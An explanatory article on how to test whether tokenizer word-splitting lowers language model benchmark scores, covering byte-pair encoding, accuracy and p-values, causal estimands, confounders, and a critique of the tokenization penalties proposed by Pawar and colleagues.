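# Testing whether a property of the input text changes language model benchmark scores

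## Scores, tokens and the three explanations of a difference

Researchers measure what a language model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers. People looking for a pattern in the model's wrong answers often blame a property of the text, such as its length, the rarity of its words, or the way the model's software splits words into pieces before the model processes them. A measurable property of this kind is an input factor. It is hard to tell whether an input factor lowers the score, because questions that differ in one respect usually differ in several, and scores on any two groups of questions will differ somewhat by chance.

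In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that language models do worse when the tokenizer splits ordinary words into several tokens, and tested this on four models and seven tasks. If they are right, part of a model's score reflects its tokenizer's vocabulary rather than its skill. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, lists such "tokenization artifacts" among the factors that change scores without reflecting the ability being measured.

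### Items and accuracy

An item is a single question or input in a benchmark dataset, scored right or wrong. What counts as right depends on the dataset. Pawar and colleagues accept an answer to a school maths problem if the final result matches, regardless of the working. They accept a piece of code if it passes three test cases. When the task is to find the names in a sentence, the model must give every person, organisation and place with the exact words and the correct type, and one error makes the whole item wrong. The strictness of the rule affects scores on its own, which is a good reason to compare items within a dataset before comparing across datasets.

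Accuracy is the average of these marks. Give each right answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0; then, for n items,

accuracy = (sum of the marks) / n.

A model that answers 430 of 500 items correctly has an accuracy of 0.86, or 86%. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that this number can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these 500 items, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that broken words lower scores is normally about generalized accuracy.

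The average also does not show which items the model got wrong, and any evidence about an input factor has to come from that information. For this reason, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should publish results item by item. Their repository, OpenEval, holds more than 8 million item-level responses from 64 datasets.

### How a word ends up in pieces

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues note in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method from a 1994 data compression technique so that translation systems could handle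 words that did not appear in their training data.

The method starts from single characters, or from bytes in today's versions. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy text in which *newest* occurs six times, *low* five times, *widest* three times and *lower* twice, each followed by an end-of-word mark. The letters *e* and *s* are adjacent nine times, and no pair is more frequent, so the first merge creates *es*. The next two merges add the *t* and the end mark, giving a word-final *est*. Two more build *low*, whose letters occur together seven times. The next three build *newest*, the ninth attaches the end mark to *low*, and the tenth creates *wi*.

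At that point *newest* and *low* are single symbols, but the rarer words are still in pieces. *Widest* is *wi*, *d* and *est*, and *lower* is *low*, *e*, *r* and an end mark. The vocabulary has 21 entries, made up of eleven starting symbols and ten merges. Five more merges would turn both rarer words into single symbols. With a real vocabulary, though, merging has to stop at some point, and words too rare to have become single symbols by then stay in pieces.

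*Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Mistral's tokenizer splits *martial* into *mart* and *ial*. Pawar and colleagues also show that it splits *Helsinki* into four tokens, while the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi splits it into three. The tokenizers of Qwen and Llama, two model families with larger vocabularies, keep the name whole. Capitalization can also change the number of tokens, as Mistral's tokenizer represents *Hollywood* as one token and *hollywood* as three. A split word is an ordinary word that a tokenizer represents as two or more tokens, so whether a word is split depends on the model.

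A given model's tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, so the same text always yields the same sequence of tokens, called the canonical tokenization. Other sequences from the same vocabulary can spell the same text, and these are called non-canonical. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, *cat* with its preceding space could be one token, a space followed by *cat*, or a space followed by *c* and *at*.

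Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits text. A text of 100 words that becomes 130 tokens has a fertility of 1.3. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, report the inverse, words per token, and check the common rule of thumb of 0.75, which corresponds to a fertility of 1.33. Among the 10,000 most frequent English words, words per token fell steadily as the words became less common. Words drawn at random from a dictionary database averaged 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, or between two and three tokens per word. Rare words and split words are thus largely the same words by design, which causes most of the difficulty in testing the claim.

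### One gap, three explanations

Suppose a model answers twelve items, six of which contain at least one split word. The figures below are invented. The third column roughly estimates item difficulty, meaning how hard an item is for reasons other than the input factor under study. Jiang and colleagues estimate difficulty similarly, by averaging many models' scores on the item.

| Item | Split word in the text? | Other models that answer correctly (of 10) | This model's answer |
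|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | wrong |
| 2 | yes | 3 | wrong |
| 3 | yes | 1 | wrong |
| 4 | yes | 4 | wrong |
| 5 | yes | 2 | wrong |
| 6 | yes | 9 | right |
| 7 | no | 8 | right |
| 8 | no | 9 | right |
| 9 | no | 10 | right |
| 10 | no | 7 | right |
| 11 | no | 8 | right |
| 12 | no | 3 | wrong |

The model gets one in six items right when they contain a split word and five in six when they don't, a gap of 66.7 percentage points.

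The input factor, here the splitting of words into several tokens, may cause the difference. If so, the model does worse with the pieces *mart* and *ial* than it would with a single token for *martial*, and the same items would score higher if their words were not split. Pawar and colleagues give an example in which Phi was told that ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind. Phi wrongly denied that ostriches "bury" their heads in the sand, but accepted that they "hide" them there. Its tokenizer splits *bury* but not *hide*. The example only suggests that splitting caused the error, because replacing *bury* with *hide* also changed the meaning, and *hide* arguably fits a premise about avoiding the wind better.

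Difficulty alone can also explain the table. Most of the other models also fail five of the six items with split words, and five of the six items without split words are easy. The gap disappears when items of similar difficulty are compared. The model gets every easy item right, including item 6, which has a split word, and every hard item wrong, including item 12, which has none. Rarity is a plausible reason why items with split words tend to be harder. One geography question in the study by Pawar and colleagues asks which country the Raysko Praskalo waterfall is in. All four tokenizers split the name, and all four models fail to give the correct answer, Bulgaria. But few texts mention the waterfall, and a model trained on few mentions of it would probably get the answer wrong however the name was tokenized. All four models correctly placed Helsinki in Finland, including the two whose tokenizers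 split the name.

The invented table does not show that difficulty explains the difference either. Each comparison at equal difficulty depends on a single item, and the other ten models may have failed because they split the same words.

Comparisons between languages raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models on dialogue games in 30 languages and found that the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. Splitting words into more tokens may contribute to the lower scores, and so may a shortage of training text.

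The remaining explanation is chance. A model with the same ability on both kinds of item will still score differently on two small groups of them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a score depends partly on which items were drawn. It also varies because the model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In Miller's worked case, the model answers each item once, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Variation between runs then accounts for two thirds of the variance. Pawar and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero, so the chance variation in their results comes mainly from the draw of items.

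### Putting numbers on chance

Statistical tests deal with chance. They start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that a split word does not affect whether the model answers correctly. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true.

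With twelve items, one can find the p-value by counting. If the model's six right answers fell on the items at random, there would be 924 equally likely arrangements, and 37 of them would put at most one right answer among the items with split words. The p-value is therefore 37/924, or 0.04. This test is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the expected direction. A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in favour of split words, which doubles the p-value to 0.08. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less, so this result is significant in the one-sided test but not in the two-sided test. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, consider a one-sided test appropriate when the question is one-sided, such as whether split words lower scores. Researchers have to choose the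 test before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick the one-sided test just to halve the p-value.

The standard error describes how far an estimate typically lands from the true value through chance alone. For an accuracy a on n independent items, Miller gives it as

standard error = √( a(1 − a) / n ).

For 430 right answers out of 500, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 83% to 89%. The 95% means that, if the assumptions hold, 95 in 100 intervals built this way over many repetitions would contain the true value.

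Twelve items are too few for that formula, so this calculation assumes a benchmark with ten items like each row of the table, 120 in all, and the same proportions of right answers. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 6.8 points here. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 53 to 80 points, and the p-value is practically zero.

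The effect size, meaning the magnitude of the difference, is 66.7 points in both tables, and only the precision has changed. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two drug trials with the same difference of 3 between treatment groups. The p-value is 0.13 when the standard error is 2 and 0.003 when it is 1. A p-value alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an input factor matters.

The p-value does not show why the gap exists. In the larger table, luck is no longer a serious explanation, but the model still gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong, with or without a split word. The calculation wrongly assumed that the two groups differed only in split words. Greenland and colleagues stress that a very small p-value does not show which assumption failed. In *The ASA Statement on p values*, written for the American Statistical Association, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016)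 say that a p-value concerns data in relation to a hypothetical explanation and is "not a statement about the explanation itself". Adding items to the benchmark would shrink the p-value further but leave the items with split words just as hard.

A large p-value doesn't show that the input factor has no effect, either. The p-value of 0.08 from the two-sided test is compatible with no effect, but also with a large effect that twelve items are too few to establish. Misreadings in both directions are common. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent errors among students, researchers and teachers of statistics, including the belief that a p-value is the probability that a hypothesis is true.

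## Four claims behind "broken words lower the score"

"Broken words lower the score" can mean four things. Models may make more errors on texts that contain split words. A trained model may do worse when the same text is split into more pieces. The model might have been better if its developers had given the word its own token. Or rewriting a question to avoid the split may improve the answer. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should state its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate, without reference to a statistical model.

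### What each claim compares

A potential outcome is the result that would follow under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurs. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, traces the idea to work on randomized trials in the 1920s and to the statistician Donald Rubin. A person with a headache has one potential outcome with an aspirin and another without it. The effect of the aspirin is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because the person either takes the aspirin or doesn't.

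Let Y(x, t, V) be 1 if a model trained with vocabulary V answers text x correctly when it receives x as the token sequence t, and 0 otherwise. Let c(x, V) be the canonical tokenization of x, and E the average over items. An ordinary benchmark run records Y(x, c(x, V), V), or Y for short. The split version comes first in every difference below, so a negative number means lower accuracy with splitting.

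The association compares different items:

E[ Y | the text has a split word ] − E[ Y | it has none ].

In the invented twelve-item table, the difference was −66.7 percentage points. Pawar and colleagues measure the same link by grouping items into right and wrong answers and comparing each group's average tokenization penalty, a number for how badly a text is split. They acknowledge that this establishes only a correlation and call bad tokenization "a weak cause" of errors.

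The segmentation effect keeps the text and the trained model and changes the tokens:

E[ Y(x, t′, V) − Y(x, c(x, V), V) ],

where t′ is a finer split of the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the set of all token sequences that spell x, and t′ has to come from this set. Unfortunately the set lacks the sequence one would most like to test. Mistral's vocabulary has no single token for *martial*, so nobody can give Mistral that word whole. Ghosh and Jyothi note that few sequences are shorter than the canonical one. Experiments of this kind can break words further but can rarely mend them.

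The vocabulary effect changes the model as well:

E[ Y(x, c(x, V), V) − Y(x, c(x, V⁺), V⁺) ],

where V⁺ is the vocabulary with the word added as one token. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, define an effect of this kind, with the probability that the model gives to the word's characters as the outcome instead of a right answer. A trained model has either V or V⁺, so one half of the comparison is always missing. They estimate it from tokens that only just missed a place in the vocabulary.

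The wording effect compares the original text with a rewrite, x′, that avoids the split:

E[ Y(x, c(x, V), V) − Y(x′, c(x′, V), V) ].

| Estimand | Text | Tokens given to the model | Vocabulary used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | different items | different | same |
| Segmentation effect | same | different | same |
| Vocabulary effect | same | different | different |
| Wording effect | same item, reworded | different | same |

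Unlike the person with the headache, a language model can be tested under both conditions without the first run affecting the second. Researchers can therefore observe both outcomes for the segmentation effect and the wording effect. For the vocabulary effect, they would need a second model that nobody has trained. That effect is also the closest to the original complaint that the vocabulary has no entry for the word.

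### The ostrich example

The example in which Phi rejects "bury" and accepts "hide" measures the wording effect on one item. The original scores 0 and the rewrite scores 1, so the difference, original minus rewrite, is −1. Phi's tokenizer splits *Ostriches* into four tokens in both versions, so a measure that only records whether a text contains any split word would give both versions the same value.

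Rewording changes several things at once. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) divides a text into the attribute under study and everything else. The isolated effect compares texts with and without the attribute while everything else has the same distribution. The natural effect also includes whatever usually accompanies the attribute. The paper studies how readers respond to texts, but the distinction applies here too, since the −1 is the combined effect of the verb's split, meaning and frequency. The paper's method requires that texts alike in everything else sometimes have the attribute and sometimes lack it. A given tokenizer always splits the same words the same way, so rewording can't fully separate the split from the other two. It can only match the two versions on chosen properties, such as length and frequency.

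Frequency alone could explain the ostrich answers. The split suggests that *bury* was the rarer of the two verbs in the text used to build Phi's vocabulary. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three older models and found them 1.6 to 2.0 times more likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise had a rarer verb phrase than the hypothesis. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found the same tendency in newer models. Llama 3 8B, which Pawar and colleagues also tested, scored 74.0 on items that fitted the frequency pattern and 61.7 on items that ran against it. Both ostrich versions have the same premise, with the verb *put*, so a more common verb in the hypothesis would make Phi more likely to answer "yes" whether or not its tokenizer split the word.

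What Phi learned about ostriches in training may also matter. McKenna and colleagues found that models were about twice as likely to wrongly label a hypothesis as entailed when they already classified it as true. The idea that ostriches bury their heads is a well-known myth, and many texts mention it only to deny it. A model that has learned this denial might reject the "bury" sentence whatever the premise.

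Even without these rival explanations, one pair would prove nothing. Verma, Lal and Van Durme (2023) found in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* that models changed 8% to 16% of their answers when items were paraphrased. At that rate, paraphrasing all 2,490 entailment items that Pawar and colleagues used would change roughly 200 to 400 answers, so anyone looking for a change in the desired direction would soon find one. In a better test, researchers would choose the items in advance and count every result, including right answers that became wrong. They would also include rewrites that replace one whole word with another, to measure how often answers change when the rewrite doesn't remove a split.

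Pawar and colleagues suggest other rewrites for future work, such as capitalizing *hollywood* or replacing *unexceptional*, which Mistral's tokenizer splits into four tokens, with *ordinary*. But *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that changing a word's case alters how much weight models give it, even when the number of tokens stays the same. Edits that preserve meaning exactly can also change how familiar a text is. According to *TokDrift* (2025), a closing bracket followed directly by a semicolon occurs 161 million times in Java code on GitHub, compared with 924,000 times when there is a space between them.

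They also suggest splitting *genders* into *gender* and *s* instead of *g* and *enders*, which leaves the text unchanged. Giving the new pieces to an existing model would test the segmentation effect, while training a model on them would test an effect of tokenizer design.

### Confounders and mediators

Rare words can lead to wrong answers by two paths:

- rare word → split word → wrong answer
- rare word → thin knowledge of the word → wrong answer

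A confounder affects both the input factor and the chance of a right answer, so it can create a link between them. Rarity is a confounder for the effect of splitting. Rare words are more likely to be split, and a model has usually learned less about them, so split words would be linked to wrong answers even if splitting were harmless. For this reason, Lesci and colleagues reject directly comparing words inside the vocabulary, such as *hello*, with words outside it, such as *appoggiatura*.

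A mediator is a step on the causal path from the factor to the score. Splitting is a mediator when the effect of interest is that of rarity, so holding splitting fixed removes part of that effect. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes the same relationship among three variables and recommends two separate regressions. For broken words, one regression would estimate the effect of splitting with rarity held fixed, and the other would leave out splitting to estimate the total effect of rarity. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) likewise classifies a common cause as a good control and a mediator as a bad one.

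A confounder is easy to confuse with a result of splitting. A text's length in characters does not depend on the tokenizer, so it can be a confounder. Its length in tokens is partly a result of splitting, so holding it fixed leaves out of the estimated effect any harm that splitting does by making the input longer. Controlling for a difficulty estimate based on other models' answers can also hide some of the harm if those models split the same words.

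Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that holding a mediator fixed can inflate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume it can only make the effect look smaller. In their simulation, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education also reduced smoking, which lowered the risk, so the estimate rose to 13 points when they held smoking fixed.

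They add that whether an adjustment is appropriate depends on the estimand. For example, knowledge of a word is not a mediator of the segmentation effect, because that effect concerns a model that has already been trained, and the new tokens cannot change the model's knowledge. Knowledge may well be a mediator of the vocabulary effect, because a model might learn less about a word that is always split into pieces.

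### How the four can differ in size and sign

Let Y₁ be an item's result with the word split and Y₀ its result with the word whole. Then

association = E[ Y₁ − Y₀ | split ] + ( E[ Y₀ | split ] − E[ Y₀ | whole ] ).

The part before the plus sign is how much splitting words changes accuracy on the items that contain split words. The part in brackets is the difference in accuracy that would exist even without splitting.

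Suppose that 100 items contain a rare word and 100 contain only common words. If no words were split, the model would correctly answer 40% of the rare-word items and 80% of the others. The tokenizer splits a word in 80 of the rare-word items and 10 of the others, and splitting raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points. The model then correctly answers 49.4% of the items with split words and 72.7% of the rest. The association is −23.3 points, which is the sum of the effect (+5) and the difference in brackets (−28.3).

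Splitting does help in some cases. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 program code split into single characters, its accuracy at describing the code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, although the same treatment lowered most of its other scores. Splitting can also help when models are trained with it. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers. The best models reached 100% with one token per digit and 85.3% with one token per number. Baeumel and colleagues favour the explanation that a single-token answer forces the model to work out all three digits in one step. But their best models with split input and single-token answers reached 98.9%, so the input may matter as well. Pawar and colleagues compute their penalties on the input alone, so they would miss any effect of how the answer is tokenized.

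The segmentation effect and the vocabulary effect can differ because a model may handle a familiar split better than an unfamiliar one. Phi received *bury* as *b* and *ury* throughout its training, so that split is familiar. If someone broke up *hide*, Phi would receive a sequence that its training text practically never contained. It could perform worse on that sequence even if learning *bury* as two pieces had done no harm. Lesci and colleagues prove that the vocabulary effect is zero for a model that matches its training distribution perfectly. Such a model would give every non-canonical sequence a probability of zero, and the theory does not determine how it would respond to one.

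Real models are imperfect in this sense. In models with 850 million parameters, Lesci and colleagues estimate that a word's characters receive about 2.7 times as much probability when the word has its own token as when it doesn't. This large effect on probability need not change many answers, because a right answer can remain the most probable even if its lead shrinks.

The association and the wording effect may even have opposite signs within one task. In the ostrich example, a text-entailment item, removing a split changed Phi's answer from wrong to right. But on RTE, the entailment dataset that Pawar and colleagues used, their one-sided test on the number of split words gives a p-value of 0.999 for Llama. A value so close to 1 means that the items Llama got wrong tended to contain fewer split words than the items it got right. The p-value for Phi is 0.225.

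### The causal argument

The argument from the association to a causal claim has four premises:

1. The tokenization penalty measures how badly a text is split.
2. Wrong answers have higher penalties than right answers, by more than chance would produce.
3. Differences in item difficulty do not explain this gap.
4. The gap appears across models and tasks.

Conclusion: splitting words causes errors.

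Premise 1 fails if the penalty rises for reasons other than splitting. One of the penalties that Pawar and colleagues propose is higher for *antibiotics* in "It is winning the war against antibiotics" than in the same sentence with *Bacteria* as its subject. The word has the same tokens in both sentences. This penalty therefore also reflects how predictable the word is, and unpredictable words may lower the score even when they are not split.

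Premise 2 fails if running so many tests would produce as many significant results by chance, or if the tests rely on false assumptions.

Premise 3 fails if the gap disappears among items of similar length, rarity and difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a case. Once a word's length in characters was held fixed, its number of tokens did not help predict how well Qwen models did.

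Premise 4 fails if only a few datasets or models account for the gap, and the RTE result for Llama is already evidence against the premise holding in every case. If it fails, the conclusion becomes narrower but is not refuted, because splitting could hurt a model when it has to copy names exactly and have no effect when it judges entailment.

The argument works by elimination, so it also requires that chance, difficulty and splitting be the only possible explanations for the lower scores. Reverse causation is impossible because the text exists before the answer. The tokens of the expected answer are harder to rule out, as the addition experiment suggests. Because every item in these comparisons keeps its canonical tokens, the four claims bear mainly on the vocabulary effect. Even if all four are true, a trained model might handle new splits well, and rewording a question might not improve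 the answer.

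## Measuring how badly a text is split

Premise 1 of the causal argument is that the tokenization penalty measures how badly a text is split. Pawar and colleagues tried two simple counts, which they call baselines, and four penalties of their own.

### Counting tokens and split words

The baseline B1 is the number of tokens in the item's text, and B2 is the number of split words. Pawar and colleagues identified words with spaCy, a language-processing library that separates words and punctuation, and kept only those made up of letters. A long number can therefore add to B1 but not to B2 or the penalties. The measures exclude the prompt's instructions, which are the same for every item in a dataset.

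B1 mostly measures length, because a 200-word passage has more tokens than a ten-word question even if the tokenizer keeps every word whole. B2 is closer to the claim about broken words, but it also grows with length, and it counts *bury* and *antibiotics* equally although Phi's tokenizer splits the first into two tokens and the second into four.

B2 also doesn't account for where the breaks fall. Pawar and colleagues point out that a person might divide *unhappiness* into *un*, *happy* and *ness*, while Phi's tokenizer may produce *unh*, *app* and *iness*. Their four penalties depend on the vectors the model has learned for the pieces, or on how well it predicts them, so they don't measure whether the pieces match the meaningful parts of a word either.

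### Penalties based on token vectors

A language model's output embedding contains a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token. The model condenses the text so far into one vector, multiplies it with every token's vector, and turns the products into probabilities. Three of the penalties use only the output embedding, so a given word always gets the same penalty. A word with a single token gets no penalty.

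For a word w that consists of the tokens t₁ to tₖ, the anomaly penalty is

AS(w) = ( a(t₁) + … + a(tₖ) ) / k,

where a(t) is an anomaly score between 0 and 1. The score comes from an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers. The algorithm picks one position in the vectors at random, picks a random threshold between the lowest and highest values there, and divides the tokens into two groups. It repeats this within each group to isolate single tokens. An unusual token tends to be alone after fewer divisions, so a short average path over many such trees gives a high score.

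The under-trained penalty adapts a method from Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They were looking for tokens that a model has hardly seen in training, such as *SolidGoldMagikarp*, which can make a model behave strangely. These tokens exist because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. During training, the vectors of tokens that never occur all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some unused tokens, here called u, and check how close every other token is to that average. Pawar and colleagues average the closeness over the pieces of a word:

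UT(w) = ( cos(t₁, u) + … + cos(tₖ, u) ) / k.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the pairwise penalty is the average distance between neighbouring pieces:

PD(w) = ( [1 − cos(t₁, t₂)] + … + [1 − cos(tₖ₋₁, tₖ)] ) / (k − 1).

The output embedding contains a lot of information about how common a token is. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) used the output embedding vectors of four models to predict the logarithm of each token's average probability, and the vectors explained 86% to 89% of the variation. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that particular directions in the output embedding mainly encode the most frequent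 tokens. One of their models was the version of Mistral that Pawar and colleagues tested. An isolation forest may therefore pick out tokens because they are very rare or very common, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Closeness to unused tokens also measures rarity. Land and Bartolo had training counts for the open model OLMo, and their indicators correlated strongly with token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. This damages premise 1 less than it seems to, because a split is arguably bad if it contains rare pieces, which the model has had little practice with. A rare word can also consist of common pieces. But severely under-trained tokens are too few to explain many errors. Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 among the 32,000 tokens of Mistral 7B, mostly strings of punctuation, and 556 among the 128,000 of Llama 3 8B.

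The zero for unsplit words is harder to defend, since a whole token can be worse than its pieces. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, models failed at least one test on 15% of tokens. When Tang and colleagues replaced each of these tokens with the best set of smaller tokens spelling the same text, 85% of them passed all three tests. In one example, a model described a game about building forts when it received *fortawesome* as a single token, but correctly described an icon library when given smaller tokens. All four penalties would be 0 for the single token and higher for the smaller tokens, even though the smaller tokens worked better.

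Small pieces make spelling and counting characters easier, so the 85% probably overstates how much splitting would help on benchmark questions. When Tang and colleagues split text more crudely, by deleting the merges that create the failing tokens, 37% of those tokens in Llama 3.1 passed the tests, but 10% of the previously passing tokens failed. In Qwen, one such deletion split *Infrastructure* into three tokens, and the model then failed on it.

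The pairwise penalty has a different weakness. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), the similarity of two output vectors reflects how far the model treats the tokens as interchangeable. The pieces *mart* and *ial* follow each other in *martial* but can't replace each other, so there is little reason to expect a small distance between the pieces of a good split. The penalty also hardly varies. The six non-zero values that Pawar and colleagues print for their two geography examples lie between 0.957 and 1.022. If every split word scores about 1, adding up the scores roughly counts the split words. Indeed, the p-values for the summed pairwise penalty and for B2 differ by at most 0.016 across the 28 combinations of dataset and model.

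### The contextual penalty

The contextual penalty depends on the surrounding text:

CP(w) = weight × ( [1 − p₁] + … + [1 − pₖ] ) / k,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first piece after all the text to its left, p₂ is the probability of the second piece after that text and the first piece, and so on. The weight is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words, including names. The penalty therefore can't exceed 2 for a verb or 1 for a name.

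Phi's tokenizer splits *antibiotics* into *ant*, *ib*, *iot* and *ics*. Suppose Phi gives these pieces the invented probabilities 0.01, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 after "It is winning the war against". Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.99, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, which average 0.28. This is doubled because the word is a common noun, so the penalty is 0.56. If *Bacteria* replaces *It* and the probability of *ant* rises to 0.30, the penalty falls to 0.42.

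Most of the penalty comes from the first piece, because a model can easily predict the rest of a familiar word. As a result, splitting a familiar word more finely can lower its penalty. Suppose the vocabulary had a single token for *ibiotics* and the whole word were as probable as before. The new token would have a probability of 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.87, and the penalty would be 1.12, twice as high as with four pieces. If the whole word were a single token, the penalty would be 0. So the penalty jumps when a tokenizer first splits a word, then often falls as the pieces get smaller.

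*How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) explains that multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces gives the probability of the word, apart from a correction for tokenizers that mark where words begin. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so each piece is at least as probable as the whole word. Averaging surprisal over the pieces can therefore make the word look less surprising than it is, but never more. A measure of bad splitting should not give a tokenizer a better score for adding pieces that are easy to predict.

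### From words to texts

Pawar and colleagues combine the word penalties into one number for the text in four ways: the sum, the mean, the maximum, and the mean of the highest few (they report results for the top three). The choice matters most when texts differ in length. In an invented example, a ten-word question has one split word, with a penalty of 1.2. A 200-word passage has 20 split words, one with a penalty of 1.2 and the others with 0.6 each. Unsplit words count as zeros.

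| Aggregation | Question of 10 words | Passage of 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.063 |
| Maximum | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top three | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The passage is about ten times worse than the question by the sum but only half as bad by the mean, because its many unsplit words lower the average. The maximum uses only the worst word, so it is less sensitive to length than the sum, but a long text still has more chances to contain a very badly split word. A score based on the three worst words behaves similarly, except that a short text with only one or two split words scores lower.

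The choice between the sum and the mean can change the direction of a result. For Mistral on the school maths problems, the one-sided p-value for the contextual penalty is 0.119 with the sum and 0.998 with the mean, so the problems Mistral got wrong had lower mean penalties than those it got right. Mistral also did worse on problems with more tokens, so the sum may partly reflect problem length.

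The right aggregation depends on how splitting is thought to cause errors. If one badly split word can ruin an answer, the maximum makes sense. Pawar and colleagues suggest that small shifts in meaning "accumulate across an input", which would favour the sum. But their contextual penalty is significant in more settings with the maximum or the top three (17 of 28 each) than with the sum (14).

That advantage depends on the doubled weights. To test what the doubling contributes, Pawar and colleagues removed it by setting all the weights to 1. The number of significant settings fell from 17 to 14 for the maximum and from 17 to 12 for the top three, but rose from 14 to 15 for the sum. Doubling matters more for the maximum and the top three because it can affect which words are included in the calculation.

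The weights are based on the hypothesis that verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs contribute more to the meaning of a text than names do, not on how a tokenizer splits words. They are an odd choice for the dataset in which the model has to find names. On that dataset, the p-value for Phi with the top three is 0.012 with the doubled weights and 0.464 without them. If splitting names caused the errors, one would not expect the penalty to work better when names count for less.

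### Helsinki and Raysko Praskalo

Pawar and colleagues print the penalties for the geography questions about Helsinki and the Raysko Praskalo waterfall. All the penalties below use the maximum.

| Question and model | Split words | AS | UT | PD | CP | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, Phi | Hels·ink·i | 0.597 | 0.341 | 0.957 | 0.404 | Finland |
| Helsinki, Mistral | H·els·ink·i | 0.308 | 0.362 | 0.994 | 0.587 | Finland |
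| Helsinki, Qwen | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finland |
| Helsinki, Llama | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finland |
| Waterfall, Phi | Ray·sko, Pr·ask·alo, water·fall | 0.644 | 0.405 | 0.978 | 1.72 | Slovenia |
| Waterfall, Mistral | R·ays·ko, Pr·ask·alo, water·fall | 0.342 | 0.466 | 1.022 | 1.87 | Russia |
| Waterfall, Qwen | Rays·ko, Pr·ask·alo | 0.387 | 0.527 | 0.982 | 0.9999 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Waterfall, Llama | Rays·ko, Pr·ask·alo | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.712 | Serbia |

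Within each model, every penalty is higher for the waterfall question than for the Helsinki question, as the hypothesis predicts. For Phi and Mistral, though, the three vector-based penalties differ little between the questions. When the maximum is used, they mostly indicate whether the text has at least one split word. The contextual penalty separates the questions much more clearly.

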